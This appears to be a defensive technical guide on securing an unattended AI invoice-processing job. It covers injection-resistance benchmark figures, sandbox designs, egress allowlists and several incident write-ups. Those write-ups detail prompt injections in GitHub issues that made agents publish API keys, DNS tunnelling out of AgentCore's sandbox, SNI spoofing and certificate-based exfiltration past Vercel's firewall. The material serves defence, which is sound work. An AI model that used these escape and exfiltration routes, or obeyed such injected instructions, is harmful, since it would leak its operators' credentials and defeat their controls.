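Providers publish injection tests in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. In the best results, few attacks now succeed. The Decoder reports results for Anthropic's Claude models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, in which the attacker gets 15 attempts. Claude Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives the result of a harder test for coding work, including jobs on software-project runners, with adaptive attackers who change their approach when an attack fails.

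OpenAI reports the share of attacks that its models resist. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives 99.99% for attacks typed directly into the conversation and 97.13% for attacks that arrive in outside content. Only the second figure applies to an untrusted file such as an invoice. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same gap in an earlier model.

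| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
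| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of attacks in outside content | 2.87% |

The two companies' figures can't be used to rank their models because the tests differ. The models in the table also have successors. A company choosing a model now should look for the equivalent results in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and in the card for Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists the latter card's section on prompt injection.

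The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Processing invoices with a ledger tool differs from both settings, so the company would learn more from attacking a copy of its own job than from any published score.

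### A small failure rate over 2,000 hostile files

If each of 2,000 hostile files independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^2000.

| Success rate per file, p | Expected successes in 2,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 0.02 | 2% |

To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the company would need a p of about one in 200,000. A test with a few hundred attacks cannot establish a rate that low, even if every attack fails.

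The 2,000 files in this formula are all hostile, but most of the invoices that arrive each night will be genuine. If two a night are hostile, the company will receive 2,000 hostile invoices in under three years. A determined attacker could send that many much sooner, although so many invoices from unknown suppliers should attract attention.

An attacker's chance of succeeding over many attempts depends heavily on how independent the attempts are. The success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.13%, and the probability of at least one success in 2,000 attempts would be 93%. But it may be that 2% of the test scenarios were open to any attempt and the rest to none, in which case the rate would stay at 2% however often the attacker tried. The Opus 4.6 results fall somewhere between these extremes.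 At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, but the attackers needed about 200.

An attacker can test and reword malicious instructions without sending them to the company. Anyone can buy access to the same provider's model, guess roughly what the company's prompt looks like, and try different versions until one works. The failed attempts would not appear in the company's logs, and the attacker might already have revised the first hostile invoice many times before the company received it.

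Still, training and filters are worth having. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the Gray Swan figure by almost two thirds, and the customer only had to change models. In Chauhan and Revankar's tests, an input filter added only about an eighth of a second per request. Cutting the chance that a hostile file succeeds from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces the chance of a breach over 2,000 such files from 86% to 18%. For a job that only writes summaries for a clerk to read, that may be all the protection the company needs.

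In the example job, one successful attack could divert a supplier's next payment. Lowering p makes that less likely but doesn't reduce the loss when it happens, and nobody can say what p will be for attacks worded differently next month. David C's advice to assume the worst case therefore still applies. In Rahman and Kim's tests, the defences that worked best against reworded attacks were an allowlist of destinations and the use of separate models for reading and acting, both of which can stop an attack without recognising it.

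## Confining the processing of a hostile file

A sandbox limits what an attacker can reach after a hostile file takes over the parser, but it doesn't prevent the takeover. In the example job, the attacker could reach all the job's credentials and the whole supplier table. A well-built sandbox would limit their access to the one invoice they wrote.

### Four kinds of isolation

Programs open files and use the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that has taken over a parser can make system calls too, so the sandbox's protection depends on which calls it allows and which kernel handles them.

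The lightest kind of isolation runs the parser as an ordinary process and has the kernel refuse some of its system calls. On Linux, Landlock limits the files and network ports a process may use, and seccomp blocks whole types of system call. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, combine the two to confine code that AI agents run. The process still uses the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in any permitted call can give an attacker control of the whole machine. *Introduction to gVisor security* describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". If a parser needs a system call that does many different things, allowing it leaves much of the kernel exposed. Wang and Zheng don't claim to defend against kernel flaws, and when hostile programs from several customers share a computer, they recommend using a small virtual machine.

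A container gives a process its own view of the file system, the network and the other running programs. Containers on one server share its kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose all of them (*Aquifer*, 2026; *Tracekit Box*, 2026). The software that creates containers can also have flaws. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in which runc, the program Docker uses by default to start containers, left open a reference to a directory on the host. A specially made container could use that reference to reach the host's files. Rashidi also describes SandboxEscapeBench, whose developers planted known kinds of container weakness, such as configuration mistakes, and found that leading AI models could locate and exploit them. Escaping a badly configured container may therefore take less expertise than it used to.

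gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host. The parser's system calls go to a component called the Sentry, which answers many of them from its own records and makes only a small set of calls to the host. According to gVisor's developers, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which have no code in common. They wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors like the one in vLLM's JPEG2000 decoder. The price is compatibility, because a parser can't use any Linux feature that gVisor lacks.

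A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, and processor features isolate it from the host. Amazon's Lambda service uses Firecracker, a small program for running virtual machines. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020) reports that Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code and imitates only a few devices. An attacker who defeats the virtual machine's kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and needs a flaw in Firecracker, the processor, or KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, to get out. Firecracker also restricts its own process, which makes a flaw in its code less useful to an attacker.

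Sources disagree on whether Firecracker provides stronger isolation than gVisor. *Tracekit Box* calls hardware virtualisation with few emulated devices the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. gVisor's *Security Model* says that the code emulating a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that its flaws are just as dangerous. There is little evidence to settle the matter. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agent execution and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and permission systems on a shared benchmark. The usual ranking of Firecracker above gVisor therefore rests on how the designs work, not on counts of successful escapes.

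All four kinds of sandbox share the host's hardware, which can leak information through timing. A file is faster to read if the host already has it in memory, so code in one sandbox may be able to infer what another has recently read. In *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) detected this signal across containers, gVisor and virtual machines whenever the sandboxes read from storage that the host kept in shared memory. They could distinguish broad kinds of website activity, such as different administrator actions, but did not extract the contents of files. Giving each sandbox its own storage device, or bypassing the shared memory, weakened or removed the signal. This is a minor risk for the invoice job, and the company could avoid most of it by running one sandbox at a time.

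### Start-up time and overhead

Three research groups have timed these technologies, using different machines and tasks. Wang and Zheng timed a command that prints a line of text. In *Nanvix* (2026), Segarra, Penna and colleagues timed a small web server from the request that started it to its first reply, including network set-up. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about a rival product, reports the slowest figures. The last column shows how long 2,000 starts would take one after another.

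| Isolation | Start-up time | Source | 2,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | 6 ms | Wang and Zheng | 12 seconds |
| Docker container | About 260 ms | Wang and Zheng | 9 minutes |
| Docker container | 570 ms | *Goldilocks Isolation* | 19 minutes |
| gVisor | 161 ms | Segarra and colleagues | 5 minutes |
| gVisor | 680 ms | *Goldilocks Isolation* | 23 minutes |
| Firecracker, full boot | 1,055 ms | Segarra and colleagues | 35 minutes |
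| Firecracker, full boot | 2,420 ms | *Goldilocks Isolation* | 81 minutes |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | Segarra and colleagues | 2 minutes |

Jain cites Firecracker's own claim of a 125 ms start-up time, which covers only the time until the application's code begins to run, with a recommended kernel. Even the slowest start-up time in the table would be acceptable for a job that starts at 1 a.m. and has until morning. Start-up time matters much more when a person is waiting for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute.

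Loading the parser can take longer than starting the sandbox. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, measured 1.0 to 2.8 seconds to load each of three large Python packages from disk, even after compiling them in advance. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a program's memory taken after it had loaded the package, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. The restore time grew with the size of the snapshot:

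restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size in megabytes

A parser that occupies 200 megabytes would therefore be ready in a little under a second. Sivaraman and colleagues also timed a container whose image was not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to start, mostly to download and unpack the image. At that rate, 2,000 starts would take almost ten hours, so the company should keep the image on its server.

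The company must take the snapshot before the parser opens any supplier's file and while no credential is in memory, because every sandbox restored from it will contain whatever the memory held. Segarra and colleagues add that each restored machine needs fresh randomness. Otherwise several machines could generate the same supposedly secret numbers.

Once running, a restricted process is about as fast as an ordinary one. In Wang and Zheng's test with the Redis database, their sandbox made no measurable difference, while Docker handled about 76% as many requests. How much gVisor slows a program depends on the work. Calculations run at full speed, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, but system calls are slower, and gVisor's *Production guide* warns that programs that use files or the network heavily will perform worse. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in healthcare,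 reports that gVisor slows reading files in sequence by 20 to 40% and adds 2 to 5 ms to opening a network connection. A model call in the same system took 500 to 3,000 ms, so the difference hardly mattered. In an article that gVisor (2021) published, engineers at the payments company Ant reported overheads below 1% for 70% of their applications and below 3% for another 25%, after considerable work on performance.

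A virtual machine uses more memory because each one has its own kernel. Jain cites a claimed overhead of under 5 megabytes per Firecracker machine, which is small next to the memory a document parser needs. Firecracker requires a host with hardware virtualisation, which some rented servers don't offer. gVisor can run without it, so it is the easier choice on those servers. Either would do for parsing invoices overnight. A container alone is a poor boundary on a server whose kernel is behind on updates, because attackers can reuse published kernel exploits with little effort.

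### A disposable sandbox for one invoice

The company could keep its overnight schedule and split the program in two. A small controller runs outside the sandbox, fetches the mail and starts a new sandbox for each message, and the parser runs inside that sandbox. The limits below are invented, like the rest of the example, and the company would set its own by measuring genuine invoices.

The controller saves the packaging supplier's email under a name the controller chooses, such as a number, and gives the sandbox read-only access to the file. It passes on the whole email because extracting an attachment requires parsing the message, and the sender controls the attachment's name. The parser also gets an empty 500-megabyte scratch folder. A hostile file could still exploit Unstructured's attachment-name flaw to write outside its intended folder, but only within the scratch folder, which will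 soon be deleted.

The sandbox contains no credentials. The company has to arrange this deliberately because a new process normally inherits a copy of its parent's environment variables, including any credentials in them (Ke, 2026, *Quine*). The controller should start the parser with no variables and add back only harmless ones, such as the language setting. It should also hide any folder that holds a settings file or a saved login. A PDF that exploited the Tika form flaw could then read only the parser's program files and the invoice being parsed.

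The sandbox also has no network connection, so a hostile file can't make the parser connect to a metadata service, an internal page or the attacker's server. A parser needs none of these. Programs that need the network require rules about where they may connect.

The controller stops the sandbox after 60 seconds or if it uses more than 1 gigabyte of memory. These limits guard against endless loops and decompression bombs. The host has to enforce them, since code that has taken over the parser would not be bound by a limit in the parser's own settings. On Linux, cgroups cap the memory and processor time of a group of processes, and gVisor relies on them to do this. Wang and Zheng's sandbox tracks resource use itself, but they accept that cgroups are stronger against a program deliberately trying to exhaust the machine's resources.

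The parser returns the extracted text as a single file of at most 1 megabyte, sent through its standard output. The controller counts the bytes as they arrive and stops at the limit. If the controller picked the file up from the scratch folder instead, it would have to check that the file was not a symbolic link (a pointer to another file), because a hostile parser could leave a link that made the controller read one of the host's own files. The process also ends with a status number that indicates success or failure.

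Finally, the controller ends every process in the sandbox and deletes the scratch folder. If the parser failed, the controller also records the message number and sets the invoice aside for a clerk. It then goes on to the next invoice, so a file that crashes the parser at invoice 40 doesn't stop the job from processing the remaining 1,960.

The controller sends the extracted text to the model, so the provider key never enters the sandbox. An attacker who controls the parser can still write anything to the output file, including a false total or a prompt injection. But they could have put the same things in an ordinary invoice, so taking over the parser gains them almost nothing. This holds only if the controller treats the output as untrusted text, and programs often trust such output too much.

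### One sandbox per file or one per batch

If the company parsed all 2,000 invoices in a single sandbox, the sandbox would start only once, but malicious code that took over at invoice 40 could alter the text of the next 1,960. It could replace a genuine supplier's bank account with the attacker's, which the attacker couldn't do by sending a false invoice. Even without network access, the code could copy a rival's prices into the output, and a later step might send them out. For this reason, gVisor's developers advise running different customers' work in different sandboxes, and the same applies to suppliers.

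Smaller batches reduce the damage in proportion. With 20 invoices in each, the company would start 100 sandboxes, which would take under two minutes in total based on Segarra and colleagues' figure for a full Firecracker boot. A hostile file at a random position could affect the invoices after it, 9.5 on average, and also the earlier ones if their text was still in the sandbox. Grouping invoices by supplier is safer only if the company can verify the sender, since an attacker can use a supplier's name.

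A company could also reuse one sandbox and restore it to a clean state after every file. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured restore times of 425 and 644 ms for two existing agent sandboxes based on virtual machines. More than half of that time was spent waiting for the agent to respond again, so a sandbox running a simple parser might restore faster. Restoring still wouldn't save much time compared with starting a new Firecracker machine from a snapshot, and any change the restore missed would carry over to the next file.

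For an overnight job, one sandbox per file is worth the extra minutes. A company that runs its parser on a cloud service should check that each file gets its own sandbox, because services such as AWS Lambda and Azure Functions often reuse a running instance for the next request. Segarra and colleagues note that a reused instance keeps its operating system state. Files that the company's program treats as separate may then share a sandbox.

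### Converting a document to a safe form

A sandbox protects the company while the parser runs, but a clerk may later open the original PDF on an ordinary office computer. Dangerzone, an open-source tool from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, makes a safer copy for people who have to open files from strangers. It opens the document in a sandbox without a network connection, renders each page as an image, passes only the pixels out and builds a new PDF from them. It can also run optical character recognition (OCR) to make the new PDF searchable.

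The method works because raw pixels have a simple format. Each pixel takes three bytes, one each for red, green and blue, so a page of known width and height should produce exactly width × height × 3 bytes. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch is 1,240 by 1,754 pixels, or about 6.5 megabytes. The receiving program can reject any other amount, and it never has to interpret a font, a form or a compressed image from the untrusted file. A hostile document may still take over the program that renders it, but that program is in the sandbox and can send out only a picture.

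The conversion removes scripts, forms, attachments, links to outside files, and hidden text that leaves no mark on the rendered page. Faint text may still be readable to a model or an OCR program even if a person would miss it. The conversion does not remove visible instructions or correct a false bank account number printed in the normal place.

The company would also lose useful information. A table becomes a pattern of lines and digits, and OCR may misread a digit in an account number. Some electronic invoices carry a machine-readable copy of their data inside the PDF, and the conversion discards it along with any digital signature. The company could extract that data in the sandbox before the conversion and compare it with what the model reads from the page. If the two differed, it would have good reason to send the invoice to a clerk.

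Conversion is particularly useful to a company that hosts its own model. If the controller encodes the pixels as a new image, the model server never receives the sender's original image data. An attack on a decoder such as the one in vLLM would have to succeed in the sandbox, where there is little to steal.

### A file-reading tool outside the sandbox

A sandbox does not confine a tool that runs outside it. In June 2026 Microsoft described such a gap in Claude Code GitHub Action, an add-on that runs Anthropic's coding agent on a software project's runner. The agent reads bug reports and proposed changes, which strangers can often submit. Anthropic had anticipated attacks through shell commands. The product could run these commands in a sandbox and remove credentials from their environment variables, and it did so automatically when people without permission to change the project could start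 the job.

The agent also had a separate tool for reading files, which ran outside the sandbox in the agent's own process. That process needed the provider key to call the model, so the tool could read the key from the file that lists the process's environment variables. Microsoft's researchers showed in a laboratory test that a prompt injection in a bug report could get the agent to read the key this way and disclose it. Neither the model's tendency to withhold credentials nor GitHub's automatic removal of keys from published text prevented this.

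Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, which refuses to read several sensitive files in the part of Linux that describes running processes. That closed the route Microsoft had found, but a list of forbidden files protects only the files its author thought to include. Running the reading tool inside the same sandbox as the shell, with the same cleaned environment, would have kept the key out of its reach without a list. Every tool that handles a stranger's file should run this way. In the invoice job, those tools are the PDF parser, the OCR program and any helper that unpacks archives or opens spreadsheets. The ledger tool has to run outside the sandbox because it needs the ledger login, so it needs its own checks.

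Claude Code has since changed. In tests reported in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), it started a confined helper process for every file it read, even plain text, though some of the reading may have happened outside that process. In the same tests, the built-in page-fetching tools in Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI checked whether an address was internal, but a shell command reached the internal page in both of these agents and in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Claude Code's protection against writing outside the project folder depended on a request for approval, which is of no use when nobody is there to answer it.

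*SaltBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write machine-checked software, ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox and blocked their access to credentials, but left the file-reading tool outside the sandbox. When the researchers later noticed this, they searched the records of 278 runs and found no attempt to use the tool on a forbidden file. They also discovered that one of their checking programs had been running without a sandbox, although its documentation said it ran in one.

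### How common such gaps are

Nobody has measured how many unattended jobs have a tool outside their sandbox, but there is good evidence that the surrounding software is often faulty. Rashidi describes the coding agent category at the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest. Contestants had to attack an agent while it was doing an ordinary task, through something they controlled, such as a web page or a file. The attack had to cross a security boundary, so changing the model's answers was not enough. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three target products, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, although the companies already knew about several of the flaws in Claude Code and Codex.

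Rashidi also reports a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that researchers had collected from public projects. The researchers had a language model suggest ways around each list, then ran the suggestions in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of bypass. These lists covered shell commands, not files, but any rule that only lists what is forbidden likewise permits whatever its author overlooked.

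The source-code audit by Zhang and colleagues gives the most detail about a single product. They collected 446 security notices published over three and a half months for OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Thirty-one concerned file paths that led out of the permitted folder, as in the Unstructured attachment flaw, and another 15 concerned symbolic links. These numbers can't be used to estimate a rate for other products, because a popular open-source project attracts many people looking for flaws, and a product with few notices may have had less scrutiny.

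Automatic scanning finds only some of these problems. Two widely used scanners together flagged 31% of the flaws in the 217 most recent notices. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for agents that raised one scanner's detection rate from 22% to 67% and the other's from 14% to 75%. But when they ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code and inspected 50 of the warnings, only six were correct. One of the six was about a sandbox mode that was off by default.

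The invoice company could test its own sandbox by putting a fake key on the host and having each tool try to read it, write outside the scratch folder, open a network connection and exceed the memory limit. Wang and Zheng ran ten such checks on their sandbox. Some tried permitted actions, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden ones. The company should repeat the tests after every update, because a new version of the parser or the agent may add a tool that starts outside the sandbox.

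## Controlling where the sandbox can send data

The parser in the redesigned invoice job has no network connection, so an attacker who takes it over can get data out only through the parser's output. Many other programs need a network connection. A coding agent has to download packages, and the invoice job's controller has to reach the mail server, the provider and the ledger. Such programs need an egress allowlist, however strong their sandbox is in other respects. Tuttle (2026), writing for the cloud company Vercel in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that code in a virtual machine with open internet access can upload anything it can read without escaping the machine.

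### How an egress allowlist works

A firewall or proxy checks every connection that a program in the sandbox tries to open and refuses any that isn't to a destination on the list of allowed destinations. It has to run outside the sandbox so that hostile code inside can't switch it off. Vercel's firewall runs on the host and redirects the sandbox's traffic through itself, so it works regardless of the program's network settings.

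A sandbox meant to refuse connections by default can fail to do so. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, a tool for confining programs. The tool did not properly enforce the network limit if the owner's policy listed no permitted domains. An owner who wants no network access at all would naturally leave that list empty, so the bug exposed people who had chosen the strictest setting. Version 0.0.16 fixed it.

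The list usually names hosts, such as the provider's server, but network traffic travels to numeric addresses. In a post on X about Vercel's filter, cramforce explains why this makes filtering difficult. Refusing to look up unapproved names isn't enough, because a program can connect directly to an address. Filtering by address is too coarse, because one address can serve many unrelated sites. A web proxy handles only web traffic, and each program has to be set up to use it.

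Vercel's firewall relies on TLS, the encryption that protects most internet connections. Before the encryption starts, a program normally sends the name of the host it wants in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The firewall checks that name against the list and passes approved connections through without decrypting them. For older systems that don't use TLS, the owner can use ranges of IP addresses instead.

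### Claimed host names and real ones

The program inside the sandbox can put any name in the SNI field. *The curious incidents with DNS in the sandbox at escape time*, by the firewall vendor Chaser Systems, describes a connection that carries the name of OpenAI's server but goes to an IP address the program has chosen. An attacker's server at that address would ignore the name. A normal program would check the server's certificate, find that it was wrong and close the connection, but a malicious one skips that check. A filter that reads only the SNI field would record an approved connection to OpenAI.

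To close this gap, the filter has to establish where the connection goes. It can look up the approved name itself and connect to that address instead of the one the program supplied. The destination can still be ambiguous when a large hosting network serves thousands of customers from the same machines, because the network may choose the customer's site from a second host name inside the encrypted request, which the filter can't read.

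A proxy that decrypts the traffic opens its own connection to the approved host, verifies the host's certificate, and reads the whole request before forwarding it. The owner can therefore permit one operation on a host and refuse the rest. Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only where the owner has configured such a rule, using a certificate authority that it creates for that one sandbox and discards afterwards.

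Decryption has drawbacks because some programs reject the proxy's certificate and the proxy handles everything in readable form. The proxy often also acts as a credential broker, a trusted program that adds the real key to approved requests, so a mistake in its destination check can leak the key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker Sandboxes had such a flaw until 30 November 2026.

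### Name lookups as a way out

A sandbox that blocks every connection can still leak data if it answers name lookups. To find the numeric address of a host, a program sends a query to a resolver, which forwards it until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. Anyone who registers a domain can run that server. An attacker's code can therefore put stolen data in the first part of a host name under the attacker's domain and look up that name. The query carries the data to the attacker's server, and the reply can carry instructions back. This technique is called DNS tunnelling, after the Domain Name System that handles lookups.

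A full host name can have about 250 characters, so a typical API key fits into a single lookup. If the invoice company's supplier table were 100 kilobytes, stealing all of it would take about 1,000 lookups, at two characters per byte and 200 characters per lookup. A program could send those in minutes.

The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found this route in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running AI agents. AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter, where an agent can run programs. AWS had advertised the interpreter's sandbox mode as "complete isolation", but the mode allowed name lookups. BeyondTrust's researchers used them to run an interactive shell, typing commands from outside and receiving the results. They published the finding on 16 March 2026, and Hadad (2026) reported the same gap three weeks later in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, for Palo Alto Networks'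 research team, Unit 42. According to BeyondTrust, AWS had closed the route by 22 April.

AgentCore runs on Firecracker, one of the stronger kinds of isolation, and neither team needed to break out of the virtual machine.

### A certificate that carries data past the allowlist

In October 2026 the security startup AIR announced a different way past an allowlist, in Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how it works. Code in the sandbox connects to an approved server and sends it a specially made certificate. The certificate causes the approved server to send a request containing the data to the attacker's server, so the sandbox itself never contacts the attacker.

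A certificate can contain web addresses where the recipient may fetch a missing certificate or check whether the issuer has revoked the one it received. AIR's certificate probably used such an address, with the stolen data written into it. The attack is in effect server-side request forgery against the approved server, and the sandbox's owner usually can't control how that server handles certificates.

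Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the method, but Hoffman could not rule it out. The flaw appeared to have existed for a long time.

Vercel's design may explain why Hoffman called the leak "very hard" to patch. The firewall passes ordinary approved connections through without decrypting them, and the current version of TLS encrypts the program's certificate, so the firewall can't read it. A proxy that opened its own connection to the approved server should stop the attack, because it would have no reason to forward the sandbox's certificate. But Vercel would then have to decrypt traffic to every approved host, including traffic that a web proxy can't interpret, such as database connections.

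The attack also requires that the attacker can run code in the sandbox, or steer an agent that can, and that at least one approved server follows addresses in certificates from strangers. A short allowlist makes the second condition less likely, which is a reason to remove any host the job no longer needs.

### AWS credentials inside an agent's sandbox

BeyondTrust reported another flaw in AgentCore in September 2026, which let attackers run commands inside the sandbox and collect AWS credentials there. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes the work of BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia. The Python library that developers use to control AgentCore has a function for adding software packages to a sandbox. The function inserted the package's name into a command and sent it to the sandbox's shell. If an attacker could influence the name, for instance through text that an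 agent had read, part of the name could run as a separate command.

AWS needed two attempts to fix this. The original check rejected five special characters but not the line break, which also separates commands. Version 1.6.1, released in April, checked the name's format instead. It still accepted almost anything inside square brackets, where a developer can list a package's optional extras, and Garcia put a command there. Version 1.18.1, released in July, quotes each name so that the shell treats it as plain text.

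| Flaw | Affected versions | What the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12530 | 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 | A line break |
| CVE-2026-16796 | 1.6.1 to 1.18.0 | A command inside square brackets |

AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) announced the original flaw on 17 June, about two months after the first fix. Customers who updated that day to any version before 1.18.1 remained exposed to Garcia's second method. AWS (2026) advises customers who can't update not to pass any untrusted or model-written text to the function.

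The commands ran inside the sandbox, so the damage depended on what the customer had put there. If the customer had attached an AWS role to the Code Interpreter, the commands could collect the role's temporary credentials. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that AgentCore supplies these credentials through a metadata service inside each virtual machine, much like the one on a rented server. Hadad found that this service did not require a session token. AWS has since addressed that, but requiring a token doesn't stop code already running in the machine from collecting the credentials.

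Blocking internet access does little to protect these credentials if the sandbox can still reach a service that accepts them. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* shows that AgentCore's sandbox mode still allowed connections to S3, Amazon's file storage service, so an attacker could use the role's permissions there without taking the credentials out of the sandbox. Customers whose code only does calculations should attach no role.

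### Why an approved destination can still be an exit

As S3 also shows, an allowlist of hosts restricts which provider's servers receive the data, but not whose account it ends up in. Anyone can open an account at a large storage service. Many services give each customer a host name under a shared domain, so a wildcard that covers the company's own storage also covers an attacker's. Tuttle therefore recommends allowing a single storage bucket, the container that holds one customer's files, rather than a whole cloud network.

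The model provider, which almost every AI job has to reach, has the same weakness. Suppose the invoice company ran its parser in a sandbox that could contact the provider. An attacker opens an account with the provider and puts that account's key in a hostile PDF. When the PDF's code runs, it uses the attacker's key to send whatever it can read to the provider's file-upload interface, which stores customers' documents for the model to use. The attacker then downloads the files from their own account. A prompt history that customers can view would work almost as well, because the code could put the data in an ordinary model request.

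This attack doesn't involve stealing the company's key. The host is correct, its certificate is genuine, and the encrypted connection resembles the job's normal traffic. Only a proxy that reads the request can identify the account it belongs to.

Lasso Security demonstrated the general problem using OpenShell, a sandbox that limits where an AI agent can send data. The default list of allowed destinations was restrictive enough that the researchers had to add OpenAI's server by hand before their agent could use its model. They still got highly sensitive data out of the sandbox using tools and permissions that the default configuration allowed. As they put it, the policies govern where data can go but can't evaluate the intent behind an agent's actions.

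### Secrets published in issues and comments

Some jobs can leak a secret without contacting any unusual server or account, because their normal work includes publishing text. For example, software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub often use AI agents to sort issues (bug reports and requests), and these agents can edit or comment on the issues. If an attacker writes an issue telling the agent to reveal a key it holds, the agent can publish the key on that same page.

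Daelman described this pattern in *PromptPwnd*, written for the security company Aikido in December 2025. The most detailed case is Google's project for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. Google's workflow inserted the title and body of each new issue into the model's prompt. The agent could run a few approved shell commands, including one to edit an issue. Its environment held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could modify issues and pull requests.

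Aikido's researchers copied the project to a private test environment and replaced the real credentials with test ones. They then submitted an issue containing a prompt injection. The model followed it and wrote the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the issue's body. The cloud token could have leaked the same way. They reported this through Google's reward programme for open-source flaws, and Google fixed the workflow within four days.

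Google had stored the issue's text in environment variables, a standard way to stop a stranger's text from running as a shell command. That precaution worked, but the model still received the text.

Daelman found the same pattern in other companies' products, although their default settings offered more protection.

| Product | Condition for the attack |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The project's workflow put a stranger's text in the prompt and gave the agent keys and a tool for editing issues |
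| Claude Code Actions | The owner lets people without write permission start the agent |
| OpenAI Codex Actions | The owner lets anyone start the agent and also weakens a separate safety setting |
| GitHub AI Inference | The owner turns on the model's access to GitHub's tools |

For Claude Code, Daelman adds that an attacker who could start such a workflow could almost always get a powerful GitHub token. This held even when the workflow kept the attacker's text out of the prompt, because the agent could fetch the text with its own tools.

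Aikido, which sells a scanner for this problem, says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with this pattern. Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable. The Gemini demonstration is much stronger evidence, since Google changed its workflow in response.

Four months later, an attack named Comment and Control showed that the problem remained. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits it to the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They confirmed that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account of 15 April. An outsider writes instructions into an issue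 or the title of a proposed code change, and the agent reads them as part of its task and leaks the project's API keys and access tokens. The name is a pun on "command and control", the term for the server an attacker uses to direct compromised machines, because GitHub filled that role in this attack.

The Gemini leak was possible because the agent took in a stranger's text, could read a key and had permission to publish. An egress allowlist would not have prevented it, because the runner has to reach GitHub. Checking the account wouldn't have helped either, since the agent wrote to the project's own page using the project's own token. Daelman recommends removing the agent's ability to write to issues, keeping untrusted text out of prompts where possible, and treating the model's answer as untrusted code. An owner can also restrict a GitHub token to certain network addresses, so a thief can't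 use a published copy from elsewhere.

The invoice job can also publish data, because its tool for emailing questions to suppliers can send a message to anyone. The tool uses the approved mail server and the company's own mailbox, but neither limits who receives the message, so the destination to control is the recipient.

### Network rules for the invoice job

The company can write a separate rule for each part of the job, so that a flaw in one part doesn't open every connection the others need.

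| Part of the job | Permitted host | Further limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | None | No name lookups |
| Mail reader | Company's mail server | Invoice mailbox only, no sending |
| Model call | Provider | Company's account only, no file uploads |
| Ledger posting | Ledger server | New entries only |
| Supplier questions | Company's mail server | Address in the supplier's existing record |

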